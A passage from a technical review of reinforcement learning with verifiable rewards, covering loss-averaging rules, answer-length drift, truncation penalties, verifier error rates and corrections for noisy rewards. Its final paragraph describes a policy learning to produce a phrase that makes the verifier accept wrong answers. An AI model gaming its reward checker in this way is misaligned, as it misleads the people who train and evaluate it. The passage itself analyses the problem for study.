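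Verma's book mistakenly gives the opposite advice, recommending the mean per answer when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. It says that the mean over tokens lets a long wrong answer "spread its penalty thin", but the table shows that every token of D bears the same penalty as every token of C under that rule. The penalty per token shrinks with length only under the mean per answer.

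### Bias relative to what?

These papers all call some rule biased, but they measure bias against different targets. The policy gradient of the expected reward contains no division by length. Dividing by a constant changes only the gradient's scale, so it keeps the direction on average. If the goal is to raise the expected reward, dividing by a constant is the unbiased rule, and D should have six times the total weight of A because the policy made six times as many choices in writing it.

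Huang and colleagues call the 1 : 2 split between right and wrong answers "sign-length coupling bias". They show that a mean over tokens always weights the two sides in proportion to their average lengths, here 400 and 800 tokens. This is a bias if the target gives both sides equal weight. If the target is the expected reward, Balanced Aggregation, rather than the token mean, is biased, because in this group it gives a token in a right answer twice the weight of a token in a wrong one.

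As evidence of the problem, they show that the loss stayed far above zero when they trained with the mean over tokens, but close to zero with the other two rules. The example shows why. Before the policy has moved, the average advantage over all tokens is $(800 - 1{,}600)/2{,}400 = -1/3$, so the loss is +1/3. The gradient can still point the right way when the loss is nonzero. Using a fixed baseline of 1/3 instead of the mean reward of 1/2 would also bring the average to zero, since 800 tokens at +2/3 balance 1,600 at −1/3, and a fixed baseline never changes the average gradient. With a constant divisor, the unequal weights therefore add some noise to the gradient but don't change its direction on average.

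Noise can matter more than bias in a run with small groups. He, Luo and colleagues sampled 128 answers to one mathematics problem and found that the variance of an answer's summed gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Under that assumption, they calculate the noise of each rule relative to the size of its average gradient. In the four-answer example the result is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}} = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}}{G} \approx 12.2$$

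for the mean per answer and the mean over tokens. Dr. GRPO has the second value as well. The variance is 1.5 times as large, so a trainer would need half as many answers again to reach the same precision.

VL Norm weights each answer's summed gradient by $1/T_i$ and then rescales the weights so that they add up to a constant. It is presented as an unbiased estimator with the smallest possible variance, but the proof treats each answer's length as fixed and assumes that long and short answers have the same average gradient. In practice, length depends on the tokens the policy samples, and long answers are more often wrong. Within one group, VL Norm weights the answers in the same proportions as GRPO, so it creates the same preference for shorter answers among right ones and longer answers among wrong ones.

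VL Norm may still help, because a model can learn faster under a rule with some bias and less noise. When He, Luo and colleagues added VL Norm to DAPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, the model needed 375 steps to reach the accuracy that plain DAPO reached in 1,000. They also allow an exponent on the length that is closer to zero, which gives long answers more influence but adds noise.

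Balanced Aggregation also keeps part of the old incentive. If answer D grew longer, the penalty on every token in the wrong answers would shrink. The effect is weaker when a group contains many wrong answers, but the rule treats a single wrong answer exactly as GRPO would. It does the same for a single right answer to a hard problem.

### How Balanced Aggregation performed

Huang and colleagues compared the mean per answer, the mean over tokens and Balanced Aggregation, keeping the rest of the DAPO recipe fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run lasted 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in programming, with eight answers per question. The first figure is the peak during training and the second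 is from the last step.

| Model and training set | Mean per answer | Mean over tokens | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

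Balanced Aggregation scores best in five of the eight comparisons. It scores lower than the mean per answer at the last step in the first row and at the peak in the second. At the peak in the third row, it scores 1.2 points lower than the mean over tokens. Huang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the eight answers was right. Balanced Aggregation was also best in five of eight comparisons on that measure, but for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris it scored lowest of the three at the end of training.

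Most of the differences are around a point or less, and the table reports no error bars, so the ranking in any one row could be chance. The late drop in accuracy is more consistent. With the mean over tokens, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 5.2 points from its peak to the last step, and in every row it fell more than with Balanced Aggregation. Balanced Aggregation would therefore bring little gain to someone who keeps the best checkpoint from a run, though it might help more if they train to a fixed number of steps.

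Of the two older rules, the mean over tokens did better than the mean per answer in three of four comparisons for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but worse in three of four for Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which hurts the mean per answer by pushing token weights further apart. Qwen3-1.7B's answers varied less, but its wrong answers were longer than its right ones by a wider margin, which makes the mean over tokens more lopsided.

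This explanation fits the formulas, and a trainer can measure both properties before choosing a rule. But the evidence comes from only two models, which also differ in size, prior training and maximum answer length (2,048 and 8,192 tokens).

### One probability ratio for a whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the per-token probability ratio described so far with one ratio per answer in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), a method Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. They found GRPO unstable when they split a large batch into several updates, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. After one update to a 48-layer model of this type, about 10% of the subnetworks activated for the same answer were different, which caused the probabilities of individual tokens to change sharply.

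GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for one token. Without the exponent $1/T_i$, small changes in the token ratios would multiply across the answer. If no token's log-ratio exceeds 0.01 in size, $s_i$ stays between about 0.99 and 1.01 at any length, but the plain product for a 1,200-token answer could reach $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves the corresponding bounds.

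Clipping then applies to the answer as a whole. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO runs. Suppose one token of a correct 400-token answer doubles in probability and the rest don't change. GRPO clips that token and keeps the other 399. In GSPO, $s_i$ rises to 1.0017, which is above the upper limit, so the entire answer stops contributing to the gradient. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached higher accuracy with the same compute on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. To train that model with GRPO, Zheng and colleagues had to record which subnetworks each answer had used and reuse them during the update.

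Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misapplies importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Their own ratio isn't a correct importance weight either. The correct weight for an answer is the full product of its token ratios, and they raise that product to an exponent to lower the variance. The exponent also lets the probability of a long answer rise further before clipping stops the update. A correct answer of 200 tokens can become about 8% more probable, one of 1,200 tokens about 62% more probable, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as probable.

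Switching to GSPO also requires changing the clip limits. Verma warns that with the old limit of 0.2, clipping would practically never act, because a 400-token answer would have to become $e^{73}$ times as probable to reach it. Without the exponent, the products vary so widely that clipping removes nearly everything and training appears to have stalled.

Verma's experience suggests that the instability depends on the setup. A GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10, but a later short run on the same model remained stable.

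GSPO doesn't remove the length effect. Differentiating $s_i$ brings down the exponent as a factor of $1/T_i$, so each answer's gradient is still an average over its tokens. *CLUE* (2026), which trains a model to interpret social interactions, uses this ratio with one update per batch. The ratio is then always 1, so GSPO's gradient weights the tokens just as the original GRPO's does.

### LUSPO: undoing the division by length

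In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose LUSPO, which multiplies each answer's GSPO term by its length. This cancels the factor of $1/T_i$ and gives all tokens equal weight, apart from differences in $s_i$ and clipping.

They developed it because GSPO had made answers shorter. In their runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, answers became much shorter under GSPO and longer under GRPO. Both methods divide by length, so the division can't be the whole explanation. In GRPO, the pressure toward short right answers and the pressure toward long wrong ones roughly offset each other, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. They would cancel exactly on average if length were unrelated to correctness. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, GSPO upsets this balance because it clips so many tokens and its uneven limits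 remove more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining right answers push the policy toward shorter answers.

The collapse also depended on the training data. It occurred with a set of image-based science questions and disappeared when mathematics problems that required longer reasoning were added.

| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mean of four mathematics tests | not reported | 37.3% | 41.3% |
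| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 | not reported | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | not reported | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mean of six image-and-text tests | 44.0% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

GRPO beat LUSPO on two of the six image-and-text tests, MathVision (28.7% to 28.0%) and DynaMath (26.2% to 24.6%). GSPO also beat LUSPO on DynaMath, with 25.9%. LUSPO's gain over GRPO across the six tests comes largely from LogicVista, where LUSPO scored 53.7% and GRPO 46.5%.

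The text models trained with LUSPO also wrote much longer answers. The average rose from 2,611 tokens to 3,940 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6,757 to 11,014 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The comparison doesn't hold the number of tokens fixed, so part of the improvement may come from more reasoning per question. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in length as evidence of greater capability, but Dr. GRPO's results show that length can grow after accuracy has stopped improving. Both methods remove the same division by length, yet answers became shorter with Dr. GRPO and longer with LUSPO. The division's effect on length depended on whether right or wrong answers dominated the update, so removing it can change length in either direction.

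### Noticing that length has drifted

Average answer length alone is a poor warning sign. *DAPO* reports that length sometimes stalled or fell for long stretches of normal training, and it uses length and validation accuracy together to judge a run. Length that keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, as in the GRPO run of Liu, Chen and colleagues, suggests that the averaging rule is rewarding long wrong answers. A steady fall in length with weaker accuracy, as in the GSPO runs on images, suggests that right answers dominate the update.

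Right and wrong answers need separate length curves, because the overall average can change even when the average for each kind stays the same. If right answers average 400 tokens and wrong ones 800, an increase in accuracy from 50% to 75% lowers the overall average from 600 to 500. Measuring length on a fixed set of validation problems also helps, since DAPO discards problems that the policy always solves or always fails, which changes the mix of training problems as the policy improves.

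The two properties that Huang and colleagues identified are also easy to log: the variation in answer length within a group, and the ratio of the average length of wrong answers to that of right answers. When the loss is averaged over tokens, a rise in that ratio from 2 to 3 increases the wrong answers' share of the weight from two thirds to three quarters, even if the reward and clip limits stay the same.

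### Answers that hit the length limit

Every run has a maximum answer length, and an answer that reaches it usually stops before giving a result. The simplest treatment is to mark that answer wrong. This penalizes sound reasoning that was cut off, so truncation is one source of false negatives.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues first tried masking, which removes the tokens of truncated answers from the loss. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. Only one of their other changes, discarding problems that the policy always solves or always fails, produced a larger gain (42% to 50%). They added the changes one after another, so a different order might have divided the gains differently.

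A trainer that masks a truncated answer can still either count its reward in the group's mean or leave it out. Suppose the limit cuts off answer D. If D's reward of 0 still counts, A and B have advantages of +1 and C has −1, as before. If the trainer drops D from the group, the mean reward rises to 2/3, and the advantages become +0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C.

Masking also means that the policy is not penalized for rambling until the limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues added a gradual penalty for this, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at the limit. In their runs, a right answer normally scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, they score +0.5 and −1.5. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a milder version that reaches only −0.3.

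Even a mild length penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four answers to a problem are right, but one loses 0.01 for its length. Without the penalty, every advantage would be zero. With it, the long answer gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58, the same advantages as if the long answer had been the only wrong one. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer is right. Without that filter, the penalty would produce full-sized advantages favoring shorter answers on problems the policy already solves.

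## Measuring reward errors and the effect of random ones

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

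$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has $J = 0$, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative $J$. The expected reward in the policy gradient is also written $J$, but it is a different quantity.

Random errors are the easiest to analyze. Their probability depends at most on whether the answer is right, so the policy can't learn to trigger them.

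### Auditing a verifier before training

To estimate the two rates, a trainer samples answers from the policy, has people or a more reliable checker label them, and compares those labels with the verifier's. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled answers are right, and the verifier rejects 40 of them and accepts 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The FNR is then 0.20, the FPR is 0.10 and $J$ is 0.7.

Labeling only the accepted answers would instead measure precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision changes with the policy even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Of the 240 accepted answers, 80 are wrong, which is a third. If the policy improved until 800 of its 1,000 answers were right, the same verifier would accept 640 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so only 3% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

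The training log can't replace the labels. It shows that the verifier accepts 24% of answers, but a perfect verifier would also accept 24% if 24% of the policy's answers were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows more generally that what a trainer observes during training is not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers.

How many labels a trainer needs depends on $J$. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give a bound for a sample with $m$ right and $m$ wrong answers. The estimate of $J$ has a relative error of at most $\delta$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, if

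$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

For $J = 0.7$, the bound requires about 1,790 answers of each kind to estimate $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence, because it covers the worst case. With the error rates in the example, the usual normal approximation requires only about 200 of each, and the 1,000 labels above place $J$ between about 0.64 and 0.76.

These figures assume independent errors, so labeling one answer to each of many problems is better than labeling many answers to a few. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem. With that correlation, 800 labels, eight for each of 100 problems, give about as precise an estimate as 170 independent labels.

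The wrong answers in the sample should also come from the policy. El Mansouri and colleagues created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to working code. Such errors may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than the mistakes a policy makes.

The errors change with the policy, so one audit at the start isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, used without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Since $J$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers rejected, it was at most 0.17 for the stronger model. The verifier also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. This evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning, and most published error rates describe a fixed set of outputs. The survey recommends measuring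 both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run.

### Which way verifiers err

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, usually because the language, format or notation differed from the reference. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on configuration. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten reference answers, all of them mathematically equivalent to the originals.

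Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more extensive test suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong, so the more extensive tests had errors too.

Language models that judge answers also tend to accept too many wrong ones, with some exceptions. The table gives measured rates for five verifiers. The first two rows are from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as reported in the survey, and the other three are from El Mansouri and colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

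| Verifier | Task | FPR | FNR | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B reward model | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

A verifier's type doesn't determine whether it makes mostly false positives or false negatives. AceMath is a trained model but makes mostly false negatives. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

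Reference answers can be wrong as well. In one set of supposedly wrong model answers, 16.4% were actually right; the reference was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Researchers can't find errors in an answer key through an audit that takes its labels from the same key.

### How random errors shrink the advantage

Let $R$ be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde{R}$ the reward the verifier gives. A wrong answer earns FPR on average. A right answer earns $1 - \text{FNR}$, which equals $\text{FPR} + J$. Both cases fit one formula:

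$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R] = \text{FPR} + J R$$

If the policy's true pass rate is $p$, the mean observed reward is $\text{FPR} + J p$. Subtracting this mean cancels the false-positive rate and leaves an average advantage of $J(R - p)$. Random errors therefore multiply the average mean-centered advantage by $J$, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign as long as $J$ is positive. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its average gradient on a problem shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction.

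GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. The table gives an example with a pass rate of 0.2, assuming the group is large enough that its mean and standard deviation are close to their expected values.

| | Perfect verifier | FPR 0.10, FNR 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of a right answer | 1 | 0.80 |
| Average reward of a wrong answer | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean reward | 0.20 | 0.24 |
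| Centered advantage, right / wrong | +0.80 / −0.20 | +0.56 / −0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.400 | 0.427 |
| Average GRPO advantage, right / wrong | +2.00 / −0.50 | +1.31 / −0.33 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 2.5 | 1.64 |

The gap falls to 66% of its clean value, slightly below $J$, because the errors also raise the standard deviation. Dividing by that standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall spread as before, so the gradient is about as noisy but its signal is weaker. A trainer would need about 2.3 times as many answers, $(2.5/1.64)^2$, to reach the same precision.

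In general the gap is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, so false positives and false negatives can give different gaps even when $J$ is the same. At a pass rate of 0.2, a verifier with 30% false positives and no false negatives gives a gap of 1.41, while one with 30% false negatives and no false positives gives 2.02. At a pass rate of 0.8 the two figures swap. False positives therefore reduce the gap more than false negatives do on problems the policy usually fails, and less on problems it usually solves.

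Random errors can also produce a training signal from a group of 16 wrong answers, which should have no effect. With 10% false positives, there is an 81% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone right answer would. These errors cancel over many batches, but they add noise, and DAPO's filter doesn't discard the group because its rewards now differ.

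### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow these averages through a whole training run. In the simplest version, they treat the policy as choosing between a right and a wrong answer to each problem. The pass rate then changes at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. The gap $J/\sigma$ times $p(1-p)$ is the average push on the log-odds of a right answer. The second factor of $p(1-p)$ converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability.

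Everything on the right-hand side is positive except possibly $J$. The pass rate therefore rises toward 1 if $J$ is positive, falls toward 0 if $J$ is negative, and only drifts with sampling noise if $J$ is zero. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors should change how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect verifier, because the policy produces no right answer to reinforce.

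Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. This holds only if $\sigma$ is the same with and without errors, but late in training the two differ. With a perfect verifier, the rewards become nearly identical as the pass rate approaches 1, so $\sigma$ shrinks and dividing by it enlarges the remaining signal. False negatives keep $\sigma$ from shrinking. According to the paper's formulas for late training, the share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, reducing that share to 1% takes roughly 2.9 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 9 times as long.

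To test the theory, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdict on each answer at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
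| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Learning clearly changes direction at $J = 0$. With $J = 0.7$ the model gained 73% as much as with perfect verdicts, and with $J = 0.3$ it gained 40% or 23% as much, so $J$ predicts the speed of early learning fairly well. But the runs ended long before any could have converged, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

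They conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. The formula for the gap predicts the same at pass rates around 15%, but it predicts the opposite for a policy that already solves most of its problems.

### Why experiments disagree about the cost

Other researchers have measured how much random errors reduce accuracy, and their results are very different. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 374 training problems of MBPP. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models with PPO and flipped the reward of every answer to some of the questions. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 36 combinations of error rates. The table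 compares some of their results with those of Rad and colleagues and of El Mansouri and colleagues.

| Study | Policy and test | One flip affects | FPR / FNR | $J$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | one answer | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | one answer | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | the whole group | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
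| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | all answers to a question | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | one answer | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | one answer | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.3 | 27.4 |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | one answer | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.2 | 18 (fitted curve) |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether a flip affects a single answer or a whole group. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of single answers did about as much harm as flipping 30% of whole groups. When every reward in a group changes from $r$ to $1 - r$, every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by $(1 - f) - f = 1 - 2f$, which equals $J$. Single flips also change the standard deviation of the rewards.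 At a pass rate of 0.95, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 4.59. Flipping 10% of groups reduces it to 3.67, and flipping 10% of single answers reduces it to 2.31.

The difference is clearest in groups where every answer is right. Flipping the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so the error has no effect. If the verifier instead rejects each of eight right answers independently with a probability of 10%, it has a 57% chance of rejecting at least one, and a single rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The correlation of 0.53 for rule checkers suggests that real errors fall somewhere between these two cases.

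The tolerance Plesner and colleagues report is less certain than their title suggests. With 20% whole-group flips, the average loss was under one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so no problem had permanently wrong verdicts. The penalty for missing code blocks stayed correct, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

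The model matters at least as much. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, the same error rates lowered one model's score by 0.2 points and another's by 27.4. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%.

Results on Qwen models also need care. In another experiment that the survey covers, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though $J$ was zero. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

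A limited training budget can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested whether more compute closes the gap, and found that it persisted as they raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32. In their fitted curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the number of answers adds 3.4 points. When both error rates are 0.3, accuracy falls by only 1.4 points, which one doubling would more than recover, but when both are 0.4, recovery would take about five doublings. In a wider test, 64 answers per problem with 30% errors of both kinds did better than four answers with perfect verdicts.

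The prediction in *Rate or Fate?* concerns longer training, so these results don't test it directly. More answers per problem make each update more precise but don't add updates. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because the training reward had leveled off in preliminary runs. They ran each setting once, so the individual results are uncertain.

They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their curves don't consistently support this. For the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters), 30% false positives alone lower final accuracy by 6 points, and 30% false negatives alone lower it by 2. For the larger model, the curve predicts that either kind alone would improve accuracy by about 8 points over a perfect verifier, which is more likely a flaw in the fit than a real benefit.

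The KL penalty is another possible cause of the large losses Gupta and Joshi found. With a penalty, training settles where the reward balances the pull toward the reference model, and that point depends on $J$. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final pass rate however long training lasts, and Gupta and Joshi use this to reconcile their losses with *Rate or Fate?*. However, the penalty in their runs was probably too weak to explain the losses. For Dr. GRPO, the same argument puts the final log-odds of a right answer $J/\beta$ above the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $J$ as low as 0.1, the log-odds would rise by 10, which would raise a pass rate of 10% above 99.9%, but the runs ended far below that level.

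Clipping may explain more, because El Mansouri and colleagues left it out of their main runs. In a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring it raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points. The test had no run with perfect rewards, so it can't show how much of the accuracy loss came from the reward errors themselves.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a trainer knows both error rates, the backward correction recovers the true reward on average:

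$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted and 20% of right answers are rejected, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$. Right answers then average $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$, and wrong ones average $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. As $J$ approaches zero, the two corrected rewards move far apart and become very noisy.

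Subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR in this formula, leaving only the division by $J$. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, $J$ cancels too, and the advantages are the same as without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, or use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

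They estimated the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of GSM8K and trained on the rest. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath and from 64.0% to 68.5% with the Llama reward model. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.3 points with each reward model. On programming problems the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

These gains probably do not come from removing bias. When all problems share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same number. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels this factor, but the factor still weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. In a test with artificial errors, Llama reached 71.0% with the correction and 65.7% with perfect rewards, so something other than error removal must have contributed. A run with a smaller $\beta$ and no correction would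 help to test whether the weaker KL penalty explains the gains.

Chance may also play a large part. El Mansouri and colleagues include a GRPO variant that corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. Its advantages are mathematically identical to those without correction, although the paper takes its weaker results as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting as well. Accuracy still differed between the variant and uncorrected GRPO by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other, so differences of two or three points between single runs are weak evidence.

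The forward correction of Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a weight that depends on the verdict:

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

The weights are the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of $1 - \text{FNR}$, so computing them doesn't require the false-positive rate. With an FNR of 0.20, they are 0.2 for an observed reward of 1 and −0.8 for an observed reward of 0. The average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for right answers and $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$ for wrong ones, or $J(R - 1)$ in general. The expected gradient therefore has the same direction as the clean gradient, scaled by $J$. The weights don't involve dividing by $J$, so they stay stable when errors are frequent.

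Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points compared with using the rule checker's rewards.

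TinyV uses a small verifier more directly. Whenever the rule checker rejects an answer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can overturn the rejection. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer, but the small model's false-positive rate is unreported.

Whether the second check helps depends on the pass rate. For the rule checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, a second model that accepts 90% of the right answers it checks and 10% of the wrong ones would cut false negatives to 1%, raise false positives to 10%, and leave $J$ at about 0.89. At a pass rate of 0.8, the gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1.99 to 2.28. At a pass rate of 0.2, it shrinks from 2.34 to 1.99, so the second check would slow learning on the hard problems.

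## Reward errors that follow a pattern

A patterned error depends on a property of the answer other than its correctness, such as a phrase, a format or a length, and the policy can learn to produce that property. Suppose the verifier accepts answer C from the four-answer example because it contains a certain phrase. All of C's tokens, including the phrase, get +0.58. If the error were random, wrong answers with and without the phrase would receive the same average reward over many batches, but here the phrase gets credit whenever a wrong answer contains it, so it becomes more common.

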